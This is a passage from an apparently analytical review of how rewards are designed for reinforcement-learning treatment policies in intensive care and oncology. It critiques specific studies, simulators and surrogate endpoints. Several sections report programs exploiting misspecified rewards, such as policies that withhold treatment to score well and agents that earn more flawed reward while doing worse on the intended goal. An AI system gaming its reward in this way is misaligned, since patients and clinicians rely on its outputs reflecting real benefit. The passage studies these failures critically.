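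The P/F ratio has a different flaw, because inspired oxygen is both an action and the ratio's denominator. A patient with an oxygen pressure of 90 mmHg on 60% oxygen has a ratio of 150. If a nurse lowers the oxygen to 50% and the researchers carry the last pressure forward until the next blood sample hours later, the ratio rises to 180 without any measured improvement. Even if a new sample shows that the pressure has fallen to 80 mmHg, the ratio still rises to 160. The reward depends directly on the treatment, as it does when norepinephrine raises the SOFA score. This flaw does not seem to have dominated the result, since the best policy tended to favour higher oxygen or higher PEEP, though seldom both together.

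The numerical tests missed at least one problem that people could see. One model was in the top tenth on every score, but it gave unusually low values to a single setting, PEEP of 10–14 with 80–100% oxygen, so it would rarely have recommended it. Roggeveen and colleagues think this could rule the model out for clinical use. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) looked for such problems in sepsis policies by having clinicians compare simulated courses of treatment with what had happened in hospital. They found that the sepsis model predicted that patients would be discharged while still on vasopressors. Changing the reward weights would be unlikely to reveal this kind of error, because it lies in the model's predictions.

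The Dutch experiment shows that reward weights matter, but it does not identify the best weight. Roggeveen and colleagues suggest that the best weight may differ between patients, depending on how much they value survival and quality of life.

### What medR rewards

Xu and colleagues compared fewer policies but more kinds of reward. Their own design, medR, gives the following reward for a step from state s to s′ after treatment a:

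R = γΦ(s′, t+1) − Φ(s, t) − λC(a)

Φ(s, t) = δ(t) · Σ ω · S · U

The sum runs over a few measurements. S scores each one between 0 and 1 for how healthy it is, U lowers the score as the measurement ages, and ω is its weight. The factor δ(t) shrinks the potential as the stay goes on, to discourage long stays. C(a) is a penalty that rises with the dose, and λ scales it.

Language models do most of the reward design. A model repeatedly chooses measurements from summary statistics, and clinicians check the most frequent choices. For sepsis these were SOFA, base excess (a measure of blood acidity), lactate, urine output, MAP and heart rate. A language model then writes 20 candidate reward functions as code. The choice among them depends on three scores, which measure whether a candidate's total reward correlates with patients' outcomes, whether it gives less reward when measurements are old, and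 whether it favours improvement at low doses.

The outcome score is flawed as printed. It adds survival to the share of time a patient's SOFA score stays within 2 points of its starting value, in either direction. A patient who improves from 10 to 4 therefore scores no better on the SOFA part than one who worsens from 10 to 16, although the accompanying text refers only to increases.

Xu and colleagues tested medR on three tasks: fluids and vasopressors for 7,501 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, ventilator settings for 2,168 patients from a database of many American hospitals, and dialysis doses for 857 patients in Amsterdam. Within each task, they kept the learning algorithm fixed and compared medR with a reward of ±100 for survival or death in intensive care (a deadline that affects how deaths after discharge are treated), a physiological reward, and a combination of the two. For sepsis,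 the physiological reward used SOFA alone. They also included a language model that divides the final outcome among the steps, and two others that write a reward function from a short request.

The table gives the estimated returns, with 95% confidence intervals. Higher, meaning closer to zero, is better.

| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clinicians' treatment) | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
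| Survival only | −45.3 (−46.5 to −44.0) | −31.1 (−32.9 to −29.2) | −35.0 (−51.3 to −17.4) |
| Physiology only | −13.1 (−14.0 to −12.2) | −25.0 (−26.5 to −23.6) | −39.0 (−51.8 to −26.1) |
| Survival and physiology | −17.7 (−18.9 to −16.6) | −24.3 (−25.6 to −23.2) | −35.6 (−51.8 to −19.9) |
| Outcome divided by a language model | −17.9 (−18.9 to −17.1) | −20.7 (−22.9 to −18.8) | −39.0 (−52.6 to −25.3) |
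| Function written by GPT-5 | −28.7 (−31.1 to −25.8) | −22.0 (−24.7 to −19.3) | −39.9 (−53.4 to −26.4) |
| medR, written by GPT-4 | −12.4 (−13.1 to −11.6) | −19.0 (−20.8 to −17.1) | −34.7 (−52.7 to −16.5) |

### Who wrote the yardstick

Xu and colleagues made all these estimates with one reward function, written by the language model DeepSeek-R1, which had no part in training. This is fairer than scoring every policy with medR's own reward. But they do not print the function or compare its scores with deaths, so readers cannot tell what a difference of 30 points means for patients.

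The sepsis results hint that the yardstick mainly reflects how normal a patient's measurements are. The reward based only on SOFA scored higher than the one that combined SOFA with survival, which would be surprising if the yardstick mainly reflected survival. A yardstick that mainly reflects normal measurements could easily produce this order, and would also put the survival-only policy far behind, whether or not that policy saved more lives. Xu and colleagues do not say what instructions they gave DeepSeek-R1. If these were like the instructions for medR, which ask for healthy measurements at low doses, the yardstick would favour medR in particular.

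They also report the results as improvements of 77.3%, 66.7% and 60.3% over the clinicians. These percentages depend on the zero point of the reward scale. If all records were the same length, adding the same constant to every reward would change the percentages but not the ranking of the policies.

For sepsis, the intervals of medR and the SOFA-based reward overlap, so there is little evidence that either is better. For dialysis, the intervals are too wide to distinguish the trained policies from one another, probably because only about 86 patients, a tenth of the 857, were left for testing. On dialysis, the survival-only reward scored −35.0, medR scored −34.7, and another version of medR, written by a smaller model, scored −39.5. All the trained policies scored far above the clinicians, but that comparison uses the same unexplained measure.

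Narrow intervals don't necessarily mean that an estimate is reliable either. The sepsis policies matched about a quarter of the clinicians' hourly decisions, in records of up to 72 hours. A few patients therefore probably carry most of the weight in the estimate, and Xu and colleagues do not report an effective sample size.

Their other evidence comes from the three scores they used to select the medR function. They defend using the same scores for selection and evaluation by arguing that the scores are not a training objective, and they test the rewards on separate patients. Using separate patients protects against a lucky selection, but the criteria are still not neutral because one of the scores, like medR, subtracts a penalty for high doses.

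### What is left when medR's rewards are added up

According to Xu and colleagues, the shrinking potential forces the program to stabilise patients early. The telescoping sum for potential-based rewards gives a different answer, and their own appendix derives it. Over N steps, the return is

γᴺΦ(s_N, N) − Φ(s₀, 0) − λ [C(a₀) + γC(a₁) + … + γᴺ⁻¹C(a_N₋₁)]

The program gets an immediate reward for an early improvement but loses that reward as the potential shrinks. If δ(t) reached zero by the end, the policy would affect the total reward only through the penalty for treatment, so the best policy would be to give no treatment.

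The sample function for sepsis in the appendix is slightly less extreme. It halves the potential every 48 hours, so 35% is left after 72 hourly steps. With γ at 0.99, discounting reduces this further, and a perfect final state adds at most 0.17 to the return. The lowest of four vasopressor levels carries a penalty of 0.0625 per hour, which comes to about 3.2 over the whole record. Three hours at that level at the start subtract more from the return than the largest possible improvement in the final state can add. The sample function for ventilation leaves less than 1% of the potential for a patient on a ventilator for two weeks, even before discounting.

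A program that maximised the sepsis reward exactly would therefore withhold drugs until the last few hours of the record, because a dose that quickly improves the measurements can raise the total reward only in those hours.

The problem is worse when patients die, because the printed function has no separate value for death. A patient who dies at hour 24 with a potential of 0.3 before shrinking, on a scale from 0 to 1, adds 0.17 to the return. A survivor with a potential of 0.8 at hour 72 adds only 0.14, and treatment penalties continue to reduce the return in the meantime.

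The trained policies were not this extreme. The vasopressor level matched the clinicians' in 78% of survivors' hours. The learning algorithm restricts the policy to doses that clinicians plausibly gave in similar states, and a network trained for only ten passes through the data may not link early doses to much later penalties. It would then respond mostly to the next few hours, where an improvement does raise the reward. Xu and colleagues report that the hand-made rewards led to higher doses than medR, and they interpret medR's lower doses as avoiding overtreatment, but the formula would push doses down whether or not patients benefited.

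They also show that, among recorded patients, total medR reward falls as mortality rises. Sicker patients receive more drugs, so the treatment cost could produce much of this pattern even without the potential, and the pattern may not be good evidence that the reward tracks survival.

### Language models as a source of rewards

Xu and colleagues' ventilation results do not fit well with their conclusion that language models assign credit poorly over time. The language model that divided the outcome among the steps scored −20.7, above all three conventional rewards, and its interval overlaps medR's. The conclusion relies more on dialysis, where that model's policy matched 50.6% of the clinicians' doses and medR's matched 66.4%. The standard deviations across training runs were 15.1 and 8.4 percentage points, respectively.

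The case against letting a model write a reward function from a short request is stronger. GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max were given the same sepsis task and list of measurements, but GPT-5's function led to a score of −28.7 and Qwen3-Max's to −15.2. A hospital that used this method would get a different treatment policy depending on which company's model it chose. The scores of medR's two versions were much closer to each other in sepsis and ventilation, which suggests that a fixed structure for the reward reduces this variation. But a fixed structure can still be wrong, as the treatment cost shows.

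### Agreement with clinicians as a yardstick

Agreement with clinicians can be measured without a reward, which makes it attractive for comparing policies trained on different rewards. Xu and colleagues measured it only in patients who survived, because they assumed those patients had received good care. In sepsis, the survival-only policy chose the clinicians' combined dose in 25.4% of steps, the SOFA-based policy in 27.5% and medR in 27.7%. The last two are indistinguishable, given their standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.4 percentage points.

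The survival-only policy may agree less with clinicians because it is worse, or because clinicians already treat toward short-term targets. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) compared a terminal reward for survival with a reward for correcting a short-term disturbance of the circulation. The short-term reward produced policies closer to what clinicians did, and it also resembled the goals of current treatment guidelines. Doctors adjust vasopressors to the blood pressure they can see, so a reward for normal blood pressure will tend to reproduce their decisions. High agreement then means that the reward captures what doctors respond to, but it doesn't show whether they respond to the right thing.

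Another test is whether patients did better when their doctors happened to follow the policy. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, applied this test to opioids and three kinds of sedative, using 47,144 stays from MIMIC-IV. They trained the same kind of program with two different rewards. The first penalized only reported pain, averaged over the stay. The second added a terminal penalty, ten times the maximum for pain, if the patient died in hospital or within 30 days of discharge. During training they divided the value estimates by their average size, so larger rewards do not automatically let the policy move further from the doctors' doses.

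For each patient in the test data, the researchers calculated how close the doctors' doses were to each policy's. Closer agreement with either policy was associated with less pain. But closer agreement with the pain-only policy also correlated with higher mortality (0.119), while closer agreement with the joint policy correlated with lower mortality (−0.316). The policies differed mainly in how they treated patients with many other illnesses.

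This is a clear sign that the reward changed the policy in a way that matters, and the evaluation at least measures deaths. It does not show that the joint policy would prevent deaths. Doctors often give more opioids and sedatives to patients who are already dying, to relieve distress, so a policy trained with a penalty for death can learn to avoid the doses typical of these patients. Patients whose doses match the policy would then survive more often because fewer of them were already dying, even if the doses made no difference.

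The weights are also less safe for long stays than they appear. Romero-Hernández and Camara chose them so that a death would always be penalized more than any amount of pain. With hourly steps and γ at 0.99, this holds at the start of a stay only if the stay is shorter than about 15 days. On the first day of a 20-day stay, the penalty is 0.21 units for the worst possible pain and 0.08 for a death at the end.

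### Using SOFA and lactate only to rule out doses

All the combined rewards so far need a weight for a SOFA point or a lactate change. Shirali, Schubert and Alaa (2024), in *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies*, try to avoid fixing that weight. Their idea is that a measurement too crude to pick the best dose can still identify bad ones.

In the first of two stages, the program learns a separate value for each of five rewards: 90-day survival, the change in SOFA over one window and over two, and the change in lactate over one window and over two. It then draws many random sets of weights, combines the five values using each set, and draws a dose with a high combined value. For each state, it removes the doses that were never drawn. In the second stage, the program learns again from 90-day survival alone, with a reward of +100 for survival, −100 for death and no discounting, but can choose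 only from the remaining doses.

Suppose that for patients like the one with pneumonia, a large fluid dose with no vasopressor scores poorly whether lactate, SOFA or survival is weighted most heavily. The first stage will probably remove it. A moderate dose of norepinephrine may score well on lactate and badly on SOFA. Because it scores well under some sets of weights, it stays, and the survival reward is then used to choose among the remaining treatments.

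In a simple simulator of sepsis, Shirali and colleagues compared pruning with ordinary Q-learning on a weighted sum of intermediate and final rewards. When they raised the weight of the intermediate rewards from 0.1 to 1, the return of the ordinary policy fell from 2 to −8, below that of a policy trained on the final outcome alone. With pruning, the return stayed stable across the weights they tried. A well-chosen weighted sum did about as well as pruning, so the advantage of pruning is that it doesn't require knowing the right weight.

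They then applied the method to 20,912 stays from MIMIC-III, with 4,917 deaths within 90 days, and used the usual 25 dose combinations. A strictness setting controls how many doses remain after the first stage.

| Strictness | Doses left, out of 25 | Clinicians' own choices still available | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (20) | 19.7 | 94.7% | 32 ± 12 |
| Medium (40) | 11.6 | 83.3% | 41 ± 15 |
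| Strict (160) | 4.1 | 49.4% | 66 ± 19 |

The clinicians' return was 51.9. Because returns here are based on survival, they can be converted to mortality. The return of 66 with pruning corresponds to a mortality of 17%, compared with 24% for the clinicians. But the standard error of 19, which reflects differences between ten training runs, equals 9.5 percentage points of mortality, more than the estimated benefit. The best result for the same algorithm without pruning was 35 ± 21.

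The estimates also rise as the policies agree more with the clinicians. The mildly pruned policy matched the clinicians' choices 11.3% of the time, and the strictly pruned policy matched them 22.1% of the time. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that their form of importance sampling is biased towards policies that resemble recorded practice, which could explain part of the increase.

As a second check, they sorted recorded treatment steps by estimated value and compared mortality in the lowest and highest quarters. Pruning made little difference to the gap, which was about 24 to 25 percentage points with pruning and 23 to 25 without it. The check is also indirect, because a network that estimated only how ill each patient was, and ranked the doses at random, could still produce a large gap.

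The policy with the best estimate comes from the strictest pruning, which removes the clinicians' own choice about half the time. That is a lot to remove based on SOFA and lactate. Shirali and colleagues report that, at the medium setting, pruning mostly removes extreme doses and combinations they consider incoherent, such as little fluid with a lot of vasopressor. That combination can be sensible for a patient whose lungs are already filling with fluid, but the SOFA score automatically penalises it.

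Random weights protect less against errors in the measurements than against errors in the weights, particularly when two of the four intermediate rewards come from the same score. If SOFA wrongly counts against a drug and few sets of weights give enough importance to lactate or survival, the first stage removes the drug and the second cannot restore it, even if the survival data favour it. In their simulations, Shirali and colleagues set the random weights to give the intermediate rewards much more weight than the final outcome. If they did the same for the hospital records, survival had an average weight of only 1/41 in the first stage, although its scale of ±100 partly compensates.

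They do not report a comparison between pruning and a weighted sum of the same five rewards on the hospital records. Whether pruning works better has therefore been tested only in simulation, where the true outcome of a policy is known.

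## Simulated patients, where the true outcome is known

In a simulator, researchers can train a policy on one reward and then evaluate its patients' outcomes by another measure. They can run the policy itself, so they don't need off-policy evaluation. If 80% of 10,000 simulated patients survive, the standard error of the survival rate is only 0.4 percentage points.

The true outcome is whatever the simulator's equations produce. If a reward leads to a bad policy even when the physiology is exactly as the designer assumed, that is strong evidence against the reward. A good policy is weaker evidence for it, because the equations may not describe the drugs' effects correctly.

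*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (Fox and colleagues, 2020) used simulated diabetes patients and added a penalty for ending an episode through dangerous glucose levels, because a program that loses points for risk at every step can otherwise score higher if the patient dies early. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gave programs flawed rewards in four simulated tasks, including glucose control, and scored them on the intended goal. More capable programs often earned more of the flawed reward but did worse on the goal. The 2026 diabetes experiment by Frost and colleagues varied the timing of decisions, not the reward. A recent cancer study tests more directly how the definition of an outcome matters.

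### When tumour growth counts only during treatment

*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates treatment of advanced prostate cancer with the drug abiraterone. The drug suppresses sensitive cancer cells but not resistant ones, and the two compete for nutrients and space. Continuous treatment removes the sensitive cells and leaves the resistant ones without competitors. Adaptive therapy therefore pauses the drug once the tumour has shrunk and restarts it when the tumour has regrown.

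With S sensitive and R resistant cells, the model is

dS/dt = r_S · S · [1 − (S + R) / (K(1 − 0.95u))]

dR/dt = r_R · R · [1 − (6S + R) / K]

Here r_S and r_R are growth rates, K is the largest number of cells the body can support, and u is 1 during treatment and 0 otherwise. Treatment lowers the limit for sensitive cells by 95%. The 6 means one sensitive cell holds back resistant growth as much as six resistant cells do, so resistant cells stop multiplying once the number of sensitive cells reaches a sixth of K.

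Every 28 days, the policy uses prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker that tracks tumour size, to decide whether to treat. It must treat at the start and whenever PSA is at or above its starting value. It earns 1 point for each month before progression, defined as the tumour being 20% larger than at the start. The return is therefore the number of progression-free months, up to a horizon of 65.

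As a check, Xie and colleagues also tried a definition that Browning and colleagues (2026) had used for a different hormone treatment. Under it, a tumour above the 20% threshold counts as progression only if it has grown during a month of treatment. Suppose a patient's PSA is 2% below its starting value, so the policy may withhold the drug, and the tumour then grows by 25% before the next visit, leaving it 22.5% larger than at the start. This counts as progression under the stricter definition but not under the alternative, because the patient was off the drug that month. Treatment then becomes compulsory, the tumour shrinks if it is still sensitive, and the program keeps collecting points.

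| Treatment rule | Mean months if growth counts only during treatment | Mean months if all growth counts |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous treatment | 15.81 | 15.81 |
| AT50: pause when PSA halves, restart at its starting value | 52.60 | 29.58 |
| Treat only when forced | 53.79 | not reported |
| Policy learned under the same definition | 53.79 | 50.35 |

If growth during breaks carries no penalty, the program finds nothing better than withholding the drug whenever the rules allow. All three training runs scored exactly the same as that rule. AT50 comes within 1.2 months of it, so the measure barely distinguishes a careful schedule from minimal treatment. Penalizing growth during breaks makes no difference to continuous treatment, which has no breaks.

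AT50's score drops by 23 months when all growth is counted. The learned policy then leads by almost 21 months, although it treats patients in about the same share of months (30.3% against 28.7% for AT50). It gives roughly twice as many courses of treatment, each correspondingly shorter. Its real lead may be larger, because 61.5% of its patients reached the 65-month limit without progression and the score excludes any time after that.

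The average also doesn't show how many patients a rule harms. Under AT50, 28.4% of simulated patients progressed more than three months earlier than they would have on continuous treatment, compared with 0.2% under the learned policy. Xie and colleagues did not penalize this harm in the reward, and they could measure it only because a simulator can give the same patient both treatments.

Even the stricter definition of progression is a proxy, because progression-free months do not measure how long patients live or how they feel. The model includes neither outcome, so the experiment shows that one definition is unfit as a reward but not how well the other reflects what patients care about.

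### How much depends on the assumed tumour

The learned policy's 50-month result also depends on exact PSA readings. When Xie and colleagues added random errors of up to about 20%, its average fell to 32.96 months. A tumour 20% above its starting size could appear to be 2% below it, so the rule that forces a restart could fail to trigger when it was needed. AT50 fell to 16.46 months, hardly better than continuous treatment. A policy trained with the same errors reached 44.49 months.

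An advantage of that training was that the reward used the true size of the tumour, even though the policy received the faulty readings. Hospital records can't offer this, because an error in lactate or oxygen pressure goes into both the patient's state and the reward.

The assumed competition between cells matters even more. The value of 6 comes from fitting the model to 32 patients, while an earlier model assumed 2. To test the policies against this uncertainty, Xie and colleagues created 32 variants of the growth and competition values and trained an opposing program to choose the most damaging one each month. Against this opponent, the original learned policy averaged 17.46 months and continuous treatment 12.72, so the policy's lead shrank from 34.5 months to 4.7. AT50 averaged 11.65 months, less than continuous treatment. The best policy trained against such an opponent averaged 25.08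 months.

This deliberately unfavorable test shows that most of the simulated benefit depends on the assumption that sensitive cells strongly suppress resistant ones. A pilot trial has also tested AT50 in 17 real patients. Their median time to progression was more than double that of patients treated continuously in the same period, but the two groups were not randomized.

### A reward for healing simulated sepsis

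In *Preparing for the next pandemic*, Cockrell, Larie and An (2022) used a simulator that does define death. It represents the lining of the blood vessels as a grid of 101 by 101 squares, on which immune cells, microbes and signalling molecules interact. A patient dies when total damage exceeds 80% of the system's baseline health. The learning program has no antibiotics, but every six hours it raises or lowers the levels of six signalling molecules for which drugs exist.

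The reward at each step is

r = damage before − damage now − total size of the treatments

The program gains up to 1,000 more points if the patient heals, with fewer points for later healing, and loses about 1,000 if the patient dies. The treatment term represents side effects that the simulator leaves out. The program chooses treatments based on blood levels of signalling molecules. Only the reward calculation uses the damage, which doctors could not measure in a patient.

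The damage terms telescope, like the potential differences in reward shaping, so without discounting they sum to the damage at the start minus the damage at the end. A simulated patient has healed when damage is below 100 and has died when it is above 8,160, so from the same start these terms give healing at least 8,060 more points than death. The separate rewards for healing and death add at most about 2,000 points to that difference. The damage terms therefore outweigh the terminal rewards by about four to one, whereas Raghu and colleagues intended the terminal reward to outweigh the intermediate ones in their sepsis formula. This does no harm here because damage defines death in the simulator, but a SOFA score does not define death in a real patient.

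The formula for penalizing death appears to contain a misprint. Cockrell and colleagues want to penalize faster deaths more, but the printed expression, 0.999^t − 1,000, where t is the step number, penalizes them by up to 1 point less. This difference hardly matters next to 8,060 points.

90 of 100 simulated patients recovered with the trained policy, compared with 61% without treatment. The same policy helped in four settings with different microbes and patients, where the recovery rate rose from 25% to 81%, 16% to 56%, 19% to 52% and 37% to 83%. These tests are better evidence than a repeat of the training conditions, although all four settings use the same model of the immune system.

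Some treated patients were still alive after 21 days but had not healed, which never happened without treatment. Cockrell and colleagues counted them as recovered if their damage was below 600, a level from which simulated patients always healed, and otherwise grouped them with the deaths. The 10% who did not recover may therefore include patients whom the drugs kept alive in a very poor state. A doctor or a family would not see this as the same outcome as death, and a longer horizon would be needed to learn whether these patients eventually heal or die. The study tested only one reward, so it cannot show how much of the success came from the damage term, the terminal rewards or the treatment penalty.

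### SOFA as the reward and lactate as a limit

Sepsis researchers usually put SOFA and lactate into one sum. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, separate them. They built 770 simulators, each fitted to the record of one MIMIC-III patient with sepsis. The program sets inspired oxygen, vasopressor dose and fluids over 96 hours, and its reward is

r = −SOFA − λ_v · vasopressor dose

The SOFA score here is a smoothed version that covers five organ systems and omits clotting. Its circulation component depends on the vasopressor dose, so the reward penalizes the drug twice.

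Lactate is part of a separate safety cost. At each decision, the cost rises by 1 for each of three conditions that is met: lactate of 4 mmol/L or more, oxygen saturation of 88% or less, and a vasopressor dose at or above a set threshold. Some of the algorithms try to keep the average cost per decision below a limit chosen by the designer, in this case 0.1. They subtract the cost multiplied by a weight, which training raises while the average is above the limit and lowers while it is below.

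Two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, ran with and without this limit, so comparing the runs mostly isolates its effect. The table shows averages for 70 test patients when the policy made a decision every 4.8 hours.

| Algorithm and simulator used in training | Mean SOFA, without / with limit | Hours with lactate of 4 or more, without / with limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, the patient's own | 5.75 / 5.74 | 8.6 / 2.2 |
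| TRPO, the patient's own | 6.46 / 6.41 | 6.5 / 2.4 |
| PPO, built from other patients | 8.33 / 7.96 | 10.0 / 8.9 |
| TRPO, built from other patients | 8.48 / 7.96 | 8.5 / 10.4 |

For policies trained on the patient's own simulator, the limit cut the time with high lactate by well over half and left SOFA almost unchanged. But no hospital could have such a policy at admission, because the simulator is fitted to the patient's whole stay. For policies trained on other patients, the limit was associated with lower SOFA scores in both cases and more hours of high lactate in one. SOFA may be lower because the safety cost also discourages vasopressor use, and using less vasopressor directly lowers the score. The differences in the lower half of the table are small compared with the variation between patients, and each policy comes from a single training run.

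The policy with the lowest average SOFA, 5.39, used another algorithm without a safety limit and left patients with high lactate for 9.3 hours. Wang, Kawano and colleagues conclude that effectiveness and safety "need not improve simultaneously". The same trade-off appeared when the program could choose the time of its next decision, from half an hour to 36 hours ahead. With TRPO, the safety limit and the patient's own simulator, this choice lowered average SOFA from 6.41 to 6.20 but raised the time with high lactate from 2.4 to 3.8 hours.

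The safety cost looks at the patient only when the program makes a decision, so lactate can rise unnoticed in between. A companion study by Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, addresses this gap. It maximises the treatment reward under the condition

P(the patient stays in the safe region throughout) ≥ 1 − α

The program applies a stricter condition at each decision, with enough margin to cover the time until the next one. If the safe region were lactate below 4, it might have to keep lactate below 3.5 whenever it acts. The study reports that flexible timing improved both safety and effectiveness compared with equal intervals. Given the mixed results in *MedGym*, the improvement probably depends on how the program enforces the safety condition.

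A policy can also meet one kind of limit and fail the other. Suppose 90 of 100 patients never have high lactate, while the other ten have it at every decision but break no other rule. The average cost is 0.1, which just meets the limit in *MedGym*. With α at 5%, the policy fails the companion study's condition, because 10% of patients leave the safe region.

A strict limit can also be impossible to meet. The invented patient with pneumonia had a lactate of 4.1 before she received norepinephrine, so she would be outside the safe region before the program chose its first dose. If more than 5% of patients arrive like her, no policy satisfies the condition. The designer then has to start counting later or limit how long lactate stays high, and either option requires choosing another number.

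### What the simulator assumes about the drugs

*MedGym* also has a version for low blood pressure, built from artificial records that another program generated from MIMIC-III. Its reward gives 1 point while MAP is between 65 and 80 mmHg and less outside that range. The MAP term is flat within the range because a reward that kept rising with blood pressure would favour the maximum dose. The reward also subtracts 0.8 times the square of the vasopressor dose, with the dose expressed as a fraction of the maximum, and 0.5 for each mmol/L of lactate above 2.

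The drug penalty can still outweigh the reward for reaching the target. A patient with a MAP of 60 and no vasopressor scores 1 − (5/12.5)² = 0.84. Raising her MAP to 66 with half the maximum dose scores 1 − 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.80. The reward is therefore slightly higher for leaving her below the guideline target of 65, unless the drug also lowers a raised lactate by about 0.1 mmol/L.

In tests of this version, patients treated by one policy trained on other patients spent only 53% of the time with a MAP of 65 or above. Their average MAP was still 78, well within the range, because very high pressures in some patients offset low pressures in others.

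The sepsis version has a more basic problem, because blood pressure is not among its six patient measurements. In its printed equations, a vasopressor raises lactate, reduces urine output and has no beneficial effect. Fluid raises blood oxygen, lowers lactate and increases urine output, with no harmful effect, although it can harm real patients. A neural network then corrects the equations using each patient's record, so the finished simulator may behave differently. But a correction learned from hospital records could also attribute the effects of the illness to the drug, as a risk model can.

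A program that gave plenty of fluid and little vasopressor could therefore score well in this simulator for reasons unrelated to good treatment. The score cannot be checked against deaths, because the study does not report them. Wang, Kawano and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with past records does not validate the simulator for treatments the patients never received, and that another set of such records would not solve this problem. They list experimental evidence among the things that could solve it.

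## Randomised trials of treatments that improve a physiological number

Randomised trials supply the experimental evidence that hospital records and simulators lack. Researchers assign the treatment at random, so doctors cannot reserve it for the sickest patients, and a clear difference in deaths can be attributed to the treatment. The trials relevant to reward design tested drugs, ventilator settings and glucose targets, not policies learned by a program. But many recorded both deaths and a number that designers use as a reward, so they show whether treatments that improved the number also reduced deaths.

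### Surrogate endpoints

Trial researchers call a measurement that stands in for the real outcome a surrogate endpoint. Surrogates usually respond sooner than deaths do and need fewer patients, which are also the reasons for using intermediate rewards. The statistician Prentice proposed the classic definition in 1989. As *Informed decision‐making* quotes him, a surrogate should "yield unambiguous information about differential treatment effects on the true endpoint". *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events in trials* lists the four criteria that came out of his work:

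1. The treatment changes the true outcome.
2. The treatment changes the surrogate.
3. The true outcome depends on the surrogate.
4. Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the true outcome does not depend on the treatment.

The fourth criterion is the hardest to meet because it requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's whole effect on death: P(death | surrogate, treatment) = P(death | surrogate).

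A hypothetical example shows how a drug can raise mean arterial pressure (MAP) and still increase mortality. Without the drug, 60% of patients have a low MAP. Half of them die, compared with a fifth of patients with an adequate MAP, so overall mortality is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38%. The drug halves the share of patients with a low MAP to 30%. Judging only by the association between MAP and death, one would expect mortality to fall to 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 20% = 29%. But the drug also strains the heart, which adds 12 percentage points to mortality at every blood pressure, so mortality rises to 41%.

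| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Low MAP | 60% of patients, of whom 50% die | 30% of patients, of whom 62% die |
| Adequate MAP | 40% of patients, of whom 20% die | 70% of patients, of whom 32% die |
| All patients | 38% die | 41% die |

In what statisticians call the surrogate paradox, a treatment harms patients even though it improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that regulators approved because it suppressed irregular heartbeats, which are associated with a higher risk of cardiac death. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased cardiac deaths.

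A program rewarded only for adequate MAP would choose the invented drug. Adding a reward for survival might not change that choice. With +15 for survival and −15 for death, three extra deaths per 100 patients lower the average return by 0.9. The drug makes adequate MAP more common by 30 percentage points, so a bonus of more than 3 points for adequate MAP, a tenth of the 30-point difference between survival and death, outweighs the deaths. If the program receives the bonus in each of 18 windows, 0.17 points per window is enough. Most designers of combined rewards try to keep the intermediate reward small, but this does not protect against a treatment that greatly improves the proxy and slightly raises mortality.

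The fourth criterion is also harder to test on data than it looks. Suppose that another drug is harmless and acts only through MAP. Of 100 patients, 60 have a low MAP, and their mortality without the drug is 50%. The drug corrects the pressure in the 30 who were less ill, whose mortality would otherwise be 40%, and fails in the 30 who were more ill, whose mortality is 60%. Patients who still have a low MAP on the drug therefore have a mortality of 60% instead of 50%, and the drug appears to do harm at the same blood pressure. If correcting the MAP lowers mortality in the other 30 to 20%, total mortality falls from 38% to 32%, whereas the association predicts a fall to 29%.

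The opposite error is also possible. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* warns that data can satisfy the fourth criterion without any causal link between the effects on the surrogate and on the outcome, because the criterion ignores common causes of both. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use. One alternative it describes is principal stratification, which sorts patients by what would happen to them under each treatment, as Park and colleagues do with their always-survivors. This approach requires that a treatment affect the true outcome only if it also affects the surrogate. The invented drug that strains the heart fails this test too, since it harms patients whose MAP would be adequate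 with or without it.

### A drug that kept blood pressure up

The drug 546C88 closely resembles the invented drug. In septic shock, the body makes large amounts of nitric oxide, a gas that widens blood vessels. 546C88 blocks the enzyme that makes nitric oxide, so the vessels tighten and blood pressure rises.

In an early trial with encouraging results, 312 patients with septic shock in 48 intensive care units received the nitric oxide synthase inhibitor 546C88 or a placebo for up to 72 hours (Watson, Grover and colleagues, 2004, *Cardiovascular effects of the nitric oxide synthase inhibitor N G-methyl-L-arginine hydrochloride (546C88)*). Doctors adjusted the infusion to keep MAP at 70 mmHg while they tried to withdraw other vasopressors. Both groups stayed at 70 or above, and the patients on 546C88 needed less of the other drugs. Bakker, Grover and colleagues (2004), in *Administration of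 the nitric oxide synthase inhibitor NG-methyl-L-arginine hydrochloride (546C88)*, reported from the same trial that the drug could promote the resolution of shock. Many sepsis policies train on 72-hour records, which match the trial's maximum treatment period.

Other measurements in the treated group were a warning sign, because the heart pumped less blood and less oxygen reached the tissues. Blood pressure alone does not show a fall in blood flow, because it is roughly the product of flow and the resistance of the vessels. If resistance rises by 25% and flow falls by 20%, the pressure stays the same (1.25 × 0.8 = 1) while the organs receive a fifth less blood. Watson and colleagues nevertheless saw no substantive harm from the reduced blood flow and oxygen delivery in the treated group.

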